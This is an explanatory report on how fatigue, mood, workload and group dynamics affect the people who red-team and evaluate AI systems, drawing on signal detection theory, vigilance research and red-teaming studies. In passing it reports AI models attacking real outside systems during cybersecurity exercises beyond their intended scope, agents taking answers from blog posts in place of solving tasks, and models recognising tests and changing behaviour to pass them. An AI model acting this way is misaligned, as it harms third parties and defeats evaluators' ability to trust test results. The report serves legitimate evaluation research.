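# How fatigue, mood, workload and group dynamics affect AI red teaming and safety evaluation

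## What people do in AI safety testing and how their accuracy is measured

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or cause harm, in order to find its faults before outsiders do. It is one kind of safety evaluation, a term that covers any structured test or review of whether an AI system is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, uses evaluation results to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

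Software now does much of the testing, but people still write attacks, judge answers, read the records of test runs and approve the conclusions. Fatigue, mood, workload and group dynamics may affect how well they do this. Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep up effort, whether from long work, lost sleep or the time of day. Mood is a background emotional state, such as low spirits or irritability, that outlasts its cause. Workload is how much a task demands of a person in volume, difficulty and time pressure. Group dynamics are the ways people who work together change one another's judgement and effort, for instance through rank, discussion or the wish to agree. To link any of these to mistakes in safety testing, researchers must first define what counts as a mistake, and the definition differs from task to task.

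### Four tasks and what can go wrong in them

Writing an attack means devising an input or a situation that might bring out bad behaviour. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among the usual methods. Testers are rarely free to try anything they like, because the designers of an exercise start from a threat model, which describes the system, its weak points and the circumstances in which someone might encounter them. In a survey of 23 red-teaming resources, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker gives them personnel files, and either choice leaves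 the other way into the vault untested.

The typical error in this task is therefore an attack that nobody tried. For example, in 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

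Reviewers assess outputs, transcripts or evidence rather than write attacks. Anthropic summarizes the question they answer as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" In one of its examples, a user with no harmful intent asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. A bad answer could still do a lot of harm, so the reviewer has to decide whether the response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. A reviewer misses a failure by passing an answer that could lead to an overdose, and raises a false alarm by marking a sound and careful answer as dangerous. A developer who acts on many false alarms may end up with a model that refuses to discuss medicine at all.

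Reviewers can make the same two errors when they read transcripts, which are much longer. A transcript is the full record of what a model said and did in one test run. Reading transcripts matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each run in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models and reports that people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand (METR, 2025).

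Reviewers read transcripts because you can't always tell from a score how the agent got it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) categorizes problems found through a literature survey and a close reading of hundreds of transcripts. Some agents in cybersecurity contests had found the secret answer in a blog post. Others, asked to reproduce a scientific figure, had read it from a text file without running the code. Models also sometimes declined a task and got the same mark as models that had tried and failed. A reviewer who skips to the correct answer and passing score at the end of a transcript will miss that the agent took it from a blog post, while one who treats every web search as cheating will raise false alarms.

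The last step in safety testing is to approve a safety claim or audit one that others have approved. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

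In this task, the error is approving a claim that the evidence does not support, and METR's review is a reminder that such a claim can still be true. Anthropic has described a similar lapse of its own. In July 2026 it said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model had professed to believe, and that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had constrained the early analysis.

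### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Cases like these show the errors people can make, but finding out whether a reviewer's condition makes errors more frequent requires measuring error rates. For output judging and transcript reading, a well-tried way to do this is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions where each case either contains a real failure or does not, and the reviewer either reports one or does not. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends it for studying sustained attention.

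When a tester reports a real failure, the result is a hit, and when the tester doesn't report it, the result is a miss. Reporting a harmless case as a failure is a false alarm, and not reporting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures that testers report. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that they report as failures.

Behind these rates the theory supposes that every case presents the reviewer with some amount of evidence of failure. Harmless cases cluster around a low amount and real failures around a higher one, but both vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and reports every case above it. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves: how well the reviewer tells real failures from harmless cases, whatever their readiness to report.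 The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold: how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion p into the point on a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

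Both formulas follow from the two curves. If zero is halfway between their centres, harmless cases centre on −d′/2 and real failures on +d′/2. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at c, the share of real failures above it, H, satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of harmless cases above it, F, satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. When the criterion c is zero, the reviewer misses real failures at the same rate as they raise false alarms on harmless cases. A positive c means that they need stronger evidence to report a failure, and a negative c means that they report on weaker evidence.

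Measuring accuracy requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate because a hit rate can fall for two reasons. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises the false alarm rate, while a stricter criterion lowers both. Much of the research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections as time on task grows, has recorded only the hit rate, so its results can't distinguish the two causes. The cause matters to a testing team because clearer instructions about when to report might correct a criterion that has drifted, but would do little for a reviewer who can no longer tell a real failure from a harmless case.

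Suppose one person reviews a batch of 1,000 transcripts while rested and another batch of 1,000 while tired. In each batch, 20 transcripts contain a real failure and 980 are harmless. These figures are invented to show how the measures behave and do not come from a study of AI reviewers.

| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Real failures missed, of 20 | 2 | 5 |
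| False alarms, of 980 | 49 | about 20 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

For the rested reviewer, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The difference between them is 2.93, and the negative of half their sum is 0.18. For the tired reviewer, the two z-values are 0.674 and −2.054, and the same calculations give 2.73 and 0.69.

Misses rise from 2 to 5, mostly because the criterion shifted. If only sensitivity had dropped, from 2.93 to 2.73, the reviewer would have missed about 2.4 failures and raised about 60 false alarms. If only the criterion had moved, from 0.18 to 0.69, the reviewer would have missed about 4.4 failures and raised about 15 false alarms. The tired reviewer in this example can still tell good from bad nearly as well as before, but lets more doubtful cases pass.

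On simpler measures, the tired reviewer would look better than the rested one, despite letting through two and a half times as many dangerous runs. The rested reviewer makes 51 errors in 1,000 verdicts and the tired one about 25, so the percentage of correct verdicts rises from 94.9 to 97.5. The share of reports that are right also rises, from 18 of the rested reviewer's 67 (27%) to 15 of the tired reviewer's 35 (43%).

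With only 20 real failures in each batch, the difference between 18 hits and 15 could easily be luck. The drop from 49 false alarms to 20 is much less likely to be luck because it is based on 980 cases. A team that watched its reviewers over a single batch would therefore have good evidence that they were reporting fewer problems, but poor evidence that they were missing more real failures.

d′ also cannot be calculated without a statistical adjustment when a reviewer is so cautious that they raise no false alarms, because F is then zero and z(0) is not finite. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe this as a floor effect, in which false alarms that start close to zero can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

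### Why agreement is not accuracy

All of this requires an answer key. Without one, a team can still have two reviewers label the same cases and measure how often they agree. But when failures are rare, raw agreement can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. If two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts with no overlap, they still agree that the other 960 are harmless, so their agreement rate is 96%.

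Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flag 2% of cases at random would both flag a case 0.04% of the time and both pass it 96.04% of the time, so p_e is 0.9608. For the reviewers with no flag in common, κ is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance. If 10 of each reviewer's 20 flags matched the other's, raw agreement would be 98% and κ about 0.49.

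But κ measures only agreement between reviewers. If 10 of the 20 bad transcripts contain an obvious failure and 10 a subtle one that neither reviewer has learned to recognise, both may flag only the 10 obvious cases. Their κ is then 1, although each has missed half of the failures. Shared training, vague instructions or fatigue at the end of a shift could all produce matching errors like these. A low κ is more informative, because when two reviewers give the same case opposite labels, either one of them is wrong or the label is ill-defined, and both are worth knowing.

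### Measuring the people who write attacks

Signal detection requires a fixed set of cases, some bad and some harmless. Testers who invent attacks have no such set, so they need other measures. Evaluators can't calculate what share of the possible successful attacks a tester found, because nobody can list them all.

Red-teaming reports most often give the attack success rate, which CSET defines as the proportion of tests that the AI system failed. This rate mainly measures the system, not the testers. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the testing company Gray Swan listed the chance that one attempt breaks a model's chemical-weapons safeguards as 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan draws attacks from public red-teaming competitions. Its figures help readers compare models, but they don't show whether the competitors overlooked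 a whole class of attack. The success rate can also mislead when it is used to judge one tester, because someone who finds a trick that works and spends the afternoon sending small variations of it will have a high rate but only one finding.

Coverage, variety and severity come closer to measuring what a team wants from its attack writers. Coverage is the share of the planned risks, methods and settings that testers actually tried. Variety is the number of distinct weaknesses they found after duplicates are merged. Severity is how much harm each weakness could do. A tired tester might make as many attempts as usual but find fewer distinct weaknesses, which a count of attempts would not reveal. Improving on one measure can also mean doing worse on another, since a week spent on one weakness in depth leaves other areas untested. CSET advises teams to decide in advance whether depth or breadth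 matters more to them. Coverage also depends on what the plan includes, so the exercise that Anthropic had never tried would not have lowered its testers' coverage if nobody had listed it.

### Why true error rates are seldom known

Testers of AI systems can rarely calculate a hit rate, because they would need to know how many real failures a batch contained, including those no reviewer reported. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, notes that failures are often rare and complex, and sometimes deliberately hidden. Some become visible only when an auditor looks at several transcripts together, so a reviewer who reads one transcript at a time will miss them, however alert they are.

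Checking only flagged cases cannot show how many failures were missed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents on common tests, used a language-model tool to flag suspect transcripts, and researchers then examined a sample of the flagged ones by hand. That check measures the tool's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. In the invented example above, precision rose even though misses more than doubled.

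A count of failures can change after publication. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. An AI agent had done the search, and it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across that set, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search misses little, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. A human team that checked itself against four known cases would have the same problem.

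The most direct remedy is to plant a known number of failures. METR's collection includes transcripts from runs in which METR instructed models to misbehave. A team could mix these with harmless transcripts and count how many of the planted ones its reviewers catch. The hit rate would apply only to planted failures, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. The collection's natural examples are also a biased sample, because they were found through unusual scores, keyword searches or human reading.

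Approvals are even harder to score, because a release can go well despite inadequate evidence or go badly without any reviewer having erred. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A model could therefore do something after release that it never did in testing, even if every reviewer read every transcript correctly.

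## Four views of where human error in safety testing comes from

A team can know that a reviewer missed a real failure without knowing why. Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Friday, and on Thursday evening a contractor passes the 180th transcript of the day without noticing that the agent copied its answer from a blog post. A psychologist might say the contractor's attention had faded after hours of harmless transcripts. A labour researcher might point to the contractor's week of violent material, piece-rate pay and confidentiality agreement. A former manager might ask who scheduled 180 transcripts for the day before a launch, and whether flagging a problem would have delayed the launch. An engineer might ask why a person had to read the transcripts at all.

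All four views could be right about this miss, but each would lead the company to spend its money differently. They also conflict on some factual questions that research could settle.

### Human limits

People who start from human limits argue that attention and judgement fail in predictable ways, so test designers should plan for those failures. The argument comes from psychology and from jobs such as factory inspection and radiology, where people search many normal items for an occasional bad one. Even a careful, well-paid and well-rested inspector misses some bad items. Asking for more effort does little good, so it makes more sense to change the task, for instance by shortening sessions, hiding known faults among the items, or having a colleague judge the same item independently. Skinner and Giesbrecht, who look for measurable causes of lapses, work in this tradition.

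The closest work to this in AI testing is about how instructions are worded. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the well-known finding that the way a problem is presented changes how people respond to it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suspected that red-teaming instructions have the same effect. Across 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers, they found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined each category of harm, while others left the definition to the tester.

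They then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from organisations such as Anthropic and Meta, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The least detailed version might name only physical harm, while the most detailed might name a recipe for one particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm were also associated with more successes, while those that defined harm were associated with fewer.

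However, Feffer and colleagues used language models in place of human testers, and they acknowledge that these models react even to meaningless formatting changes. Their experiment does not show how strongly the same wording would sway people. It still gives teams a reason to try rewriting the brief before hiring reviewers, since rewriting costs far less.

The weakness of the human-limits case is that it draws on jobs, such as factory inspection, that differ from AI safety testing. A factory inspector usually knows what a cracked part looks like and can judge one in seconds, but someone reading a long transcript has to follow what the agent was trying to do and may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

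### Working conditions

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, look at the tester as a worker. They ask who does red teaming, on what terms, and what harm it does them. They compare it with content moderation, the job of checking what people post on social media.

Gillespie and colleagues use the comparison with content moderation to explain error as well as suffering. Social media platforms first had their own engineers and other employees judge what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Later, moderators reported post-traumatic stress disorder, and some sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies going the same way. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and companies increasingly outsource the work to vendors, often overseas,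 where workers have less protection.

Red teaming adds its own strain because a tester may have to imagine being a trafficker or a harasser, work out what such a person would ask, and then read the model's answer. One red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposed a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Such work can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Companies may offer counselling, but testers on insecure contracts may be afraid to use it. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one public event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues replied that people may need help without asking for it.

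Confidentiality agreements have long kept content moderators from speaking up about their working conditions, and they may keep red-teamers from raising concerns in public. Secrecy also means that outside researchers get few chances to study commercial red teams, so they cannot find out which harms those teams overlook.

People inside the companies share some of these worries. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop on how companies choose red-teamers, what blind spots the tests have, and how harmful material affects the people who handle it. The twelve organisers included Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming efforts at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded and led Microsoft's AI red team. They suggested that resilience could affect both how well testers cope and how productively they assess a model.

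Two years later, in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) invited companies, academics and nonprofits to their HEARTS workshop at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in Barcelona that April. In the call for participants, they wrote that it was still unclear how to expand red teaming while protecting evaluators' expertise and well-being. They proposed to work on libraries of test scenarios and ways to check automated testing against human experts.

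None of these texts measures accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues say that their essay is not based on a study of their own and that little research exists on the psychological effects of red teaming. The other two texts are workshop proposals. Ryland Shaw, Mary Gray and Jina Suh signed both of the 2024 texts, so those two should not count as independent support. The case that such work can harm people is fairly strong because it rests on long experience with moderators. That harm could plausibly lead testers to miss failures, but none of these texts demonstrates that it does.

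### Organisation

A tester in perfect health can still work on the wrong problem, or find an important one that nobody acts on. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the material for this view. The research, done for the Data & Society Research Institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, included interviews with 26 practitioners and participants, mostly under pseudonyms, and observation of three public red-teaming events.

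Money and time limit what gets red-teamed before any tester starts work. An industry practitioner called Jasmine said that her team red-teamed only major releases, because doing it for every change of settings would cost too much and slow down experiments. Her red teamers would therefore have no chance to catch a fault when it arrived with a minor update, however alert they were. Even for larger releases, red teaming in industry competes for time and attention with the rest of the release cycle, according to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on tools that have testers write attacks in the voice of an invented character.

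Pay also affects the attacks people write. Ryan, another practitioner, said of crowdworkers, "People just want to hurry up and get paid." Singh and colleagues recall that some of Anthropic's early crowdworkers reused one template, which asked for an insulting word for a particular group starting with a particular letter, and changed only the group and letter. This is a sensible way to earn more when pay depends on finished tasks, though a supervisor might read it as laziness or tiredness.

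A list of risks can narrow the search too. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, the organisers of a public red-teaming event gave participants 21 categories of harm. Paras, one of the interviewees, said such a list helps people get started, but that they tend to fall back on it even when invited to look beyond it.

The interviews also cover what happened after testers found a problem. Some contractors chose not to tell a company about a safety issue because they might later want to discuss it publicly and feared that doing so would break their confidentiality agreement. Companies rarely told outside testers how they had used the results, and David, who audits algorithms, could not tell whether his feedback had changed anything. Jasmine said that the people who know how to reduce a model's harms are far removed from the people who control how customers use it.

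On this account, a better-rested tester would not have helped in any of these cases. The 26 interviews can show that such things happen, but not how often. The quoted conversations date largely from the second half of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when many companies were still developing their procedures. The Alliance had helped to host the DEF CON event that its researchers observed. Interviews are also likely to make organisational faults look larger than lapses of attention, because practitioners can easily remember a finding that a manager ignored but cannot report a failure they never noticed.

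### Automation

Advocates of automation would replace contractors with software. It can send attacks or read transcripts all night without getting bored or upset, and it can do far more of both. Singh and colleagues note that a Google DeepMind study, in which one language model attacked another, tested roughly ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworker study. The DeepMind researchers found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the target model's training data, which someone judging one answer at a time could hardly have spotted.

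*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a more direct comparison of the success rates of manual and automated attacks, using the same challenges for both. Automated attacks had the higher rate on most challenges. They did best on those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. If users chose their own method, part of the gap could come from more skilled users choosing to automate. Even so, the result fits the claim that machines should do the repetitive work, which is also the work people do worst as they tire.

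Another argument for automation is that it can spare people material that might harm them. But Gillespie and colleagues fear that it will also make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from caring for the people who still do it. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, add that the field has no standard measure of whether red teaming has succeeded. They conclude that automation should complement human judgement, not replace it.

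Many practitioners already combine human and automated testing. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), a Google DeepMind publication, describes a system that tests image generators by automatically extending attacks written by people. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025) wanted experts from many fields to write the initial problems before anyone trained an automated tool on them.

### What each view would pay for

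People holding almost any of these views would support some of the same measures. A break, for example, rests a reviewer's attention and takes them away from upsetting material. In *PersonaTeaming*, practitioners observed that writing as someone else gave them some psychological distance, so a tool meant to produce better attacks might also make the work easier to bear. But when money is short, people with different views would fund different measures first.

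| Starting point | What to pay for first | A failure this would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Human limits | Shorter sessions, planted failures, clearer instructions | A reviewer reports a fault and nobody fixes it |
| Working conditions | Secure contracts, counselling, the right to refuse material | A contented reviewer overlooks a rare fault |
| Organisation | More time before release, power to delay it, a duty to answer reports | Everyone has time and nobody notices |
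| Automation | Software that writes attacks and reads transcripts | The software searches for the wrong thing |

An invented example shows why sensible people could rank these views differently. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. The test plan covers areas that contain 60 of them, the testers notice 45 of those, and the company fixes 30 of the 45. If the testers noticed all 60 and the company still fixed two thirds of what they reported, it would fix 40 faults. If the company fixed everything its actual testers reported, it would fix 45. If the plan covered every area, and the testers and company noticed and fixed faults at the same rates as before, it would fix 50. On these figures, the view that blames the organisation is stronger.

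Now suppose that the plan covers 90 of the faults, the testers notice 45 and the company fixes 40. Flawless testers would double the number fixed to 80, while perfect coverage and perfect follow-up would each add only about five. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what share of the faults the plan covers, what share of those the testers notice and what share of those the company fixes. No company can list all the faults in its model, so people tend to estimate these shares from experience in their own field.

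The calculation also assumes that each proportion can change without affecting the others, which is doubtful. Testers who never hear what happened to their reports may search less thoroughly. Extra time before a release might allow both a broader test plan and more sleep for reviewers.

### Where the views disagree

Designing around human limits makes sense only if fatigue causes a large loss of performance in skilled work with real stakes, because shorter sessions and repeated reviews use up expensive hours. A loss as large as the tired reviewer's in the earlier invented example would justify rebuilding a team's rota, but a drop of one or two percentage points in the hit rate might not. Unlike a student watching for dots on a laboratory screen, a specialist has reason to care and expertise to fall back on, but the specialist's task is also harder.

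Distress raises a different problem because it could harm testers without making them less accurate. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in South Korea, and asked them to provoke biased answers from language models. The participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group. They also felt more able to influence things, and they used their experience of discrimination to develop strategies for finding bias. That experience may have made the task both more painful and easier to do well. But each session lasted two and a half hours at most, and the researchers had turned away applicants with certain trauma symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about people who do this work for months. If distress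 turned out not to affect accuracy, companies would still have a duty to protect their testers, but they could not justify that protection as a way to find more faults.

The organisational view is that the time and authority testers are given matter more than anything about the individual tester. A company could test this on its own history by sorting the faults that surfaced after release into those in areas nobody tested, those that a tester saw and passed, and those that someone reported but nobody acted on. Many ignored reports would support the organisational view, while many faults that testers had passed would support the case for human limits. The sorting would need care, because a fault passed by a reviewer who had four minutes for an hour's reading is due to the schedule as much as to the reviewer.

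People also disagree about whether a larger team makes fewer errors. Amari, a student at the DEF CON event, told Singh and colleagues that the more people try a system, the safer it will get. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies were recruiting people "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. Both could be right, depending on what the newcomers add. If two reviewers each catch 75% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 6%. If they miss the same failures, together they still miss 25%, no better than one reviewer alone. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did, which suggests that a team's makeup can matter as much as its size.

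People disagree about where human error enters when a machine takes over reading the transcripts. Someone still has to write the machine's instructions and decide what to do with its report, and Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions change what it finds. Sam, an industry practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues, asked how he could trust a language model to do the red-teaming job he thought it was doing. A manager who has the same doubt but can't check the machine's work may approve its mistakes, and it can repeat one mistake across a million transcripts before anyone looks.

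## Time on task and the search for rare failures

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people get worse at spotting rare events over a single sitting. In 1943 Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and built a laboratory version of their job. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move round a blank face in regular jumps and had to report its occasional double jumps. According to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, detections dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

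People can start missing rare targets well before half an hour. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which most images stay on a screen for 0.8 seconds and a few stay for 1.12, and people start missing the longer ones within three minutes. The smooth curve of declining detection comes from averaging many people, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that it rarely fits any one of them. A team lead therefore can't use it to predict when a particular reviewer will start to miss things.

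Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or not looking

The fall in detections that Mackworth found could mean that observers had become worse at telling a double jump from a single one (a lower d′) or that they wanted more evidence before reporting one (a higher c). In 1963 two research teams tested this using signal detection theory and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, although detections did not fall in their experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand, found that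 sensitivity fell, even when observers had to choose between set alternatives and their readiness to report could not affect the result.

In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, listeners who judged whether a tone was slightly louder than usual lost sensitivity at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. Other listeners, who had to detect a tone in a burst of noise, did not lose sensitivity at either speed. All four groups made fewer hits and fewer false alarms as time passed, the usual sign of a stricter criterion.

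In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority, including many for which Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these losses could be an illusion, because observers in modern vigilance tasks raise so few false alarms.

An invented example shows how the floor effect mentioned earlier can mislead. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of real failures in the first hour and 78% in the second, and raises no false alarms on the 200 harmless cases in each hour. To calculate d′, the analyst has to replace the false-alarm rate of zero with some small value, the same for both hours, so the drop of about 0.5 in z(H) looks like an equal drop in d′. But a reviewer whose d′ stayed at 4 while their criterion rose by 0.5 would have the same hit rates, and almost half the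 time would raise no false alarms in either hour. These counts therefore can't show whether the reviewer's sensitivity fell or their criterion rose.

Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets than words for household objects. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate agree that a floor on false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think Thomson and colleagues neglected much of the older evidence, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never falls.

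A simpler possibility is that the observer stops looking for a while. Suppose the rested reviewer from the earlier example, with H at 0.90 and F at 0.05, starts passing one transcript in five without reading it. The hit rate falls to 0.72 and the false alarm rate to 0.04. By the usual formulas, d′ drops from 2.93 to 2.33 and c rises from 0.18 to 0.58, so the reviewer seems both less able and more cautious, even though their performance on the transcripts they read hasn't changed.

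Such lapses may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. One study measured how detections rose with signal strength early and late in a session, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses late in the session. When other researchers applied the same method to a much larger dataset, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity.

AI testing teams could borrow this method by planting some obvious failures and some subtle ones. A reviewer who misses only the subtle ones may have lost sensitivity or started to require stronger evidence before flagging a transcript, but one who also misses an agent openly saying it will delete a company's files probably wasn't reading. Teams could also ask reviewers to rate their confidence on each transcript instead of answering yes or no, as Parasuraman did. Each confidence level then serves as a separate threshold,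 and "slightly suspicious" ratings of harmless transcripts can provide the false alarms that yes-or-no verdicts lack.

### Why people get worse

Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline as well as its nature. According to overload theories, watching for a faint signal is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than a person can restore it. In support of this view, harder tasks often produce a steeper decline, and loss of sleep makes it steeper still. According to underload theories, the cause is monotony. When people have little to respond to, they do the task without thinking and their minds wander. In support of this view, people have sometimes done worse on an easy monitoring task than on two tasks at once, and they report more stray thoughts as a session goes on.

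The two accounts can be reconciled if performance is best under moderate demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though the result has not always replicated. The distinction matters for a testing team because an overloaded reviewer needs simpler cases, while a bored one needs more varied or demanding ones.

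According to motivational theories, people have as much mental capacity at the end of a session as at the start but become less willing to use it. They weigh the value of continuing against the value of doing something else, perhaps without being aware of it. Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decline in performance is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers impose a dull monitoring task with no real consequences. Rewards improve performance, but only briefly.

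Changing expectations could also explain the drop in reports, even without fatigue. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig argued that people begin a session expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig's analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major reason why people's criterion for reporting a target becomes stricter. The same could easily happen in AI testing. A new reviewer may train on transcripts in which half show a failure, then start on a queue in which one in 500 does. Their reports would fall over the first morning even if they stayed fully alert. If a practice session with a realistic proportion of failures removes the drop, expectation was probably the cause.

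Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one theory will explain every case. Much of the evidence also comes from laboratory tasks, so it may not apply to skilled work.

### What happened with mammograms

The largest test in skilled work comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If readers tire during a batch and both read it in the same order, both will be most tired when they reach the same women's images. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of reversing the order for one reader, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Women near the end of one reader's batch would then be near the start of the other's. If a fresh reader caught a cancer that a tired one had missed, the two would disagree, and a further reader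 or a group would settle the case.

The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. They disagreed in 3.43% of cases with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. The researchers had hoped that opposite orders would help find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

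This does not prove that readers stayed equally sharp, because the batches were short, with a median of 35 women. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision on the computer system and might have been influenced by it. But the trial recorded the time of every decision, which let a later study follow readers through much longer sessions.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since last taking a break of at least 20 minutes. It also followed the women for three years to find cancers that screening had missed.

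| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Mean time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
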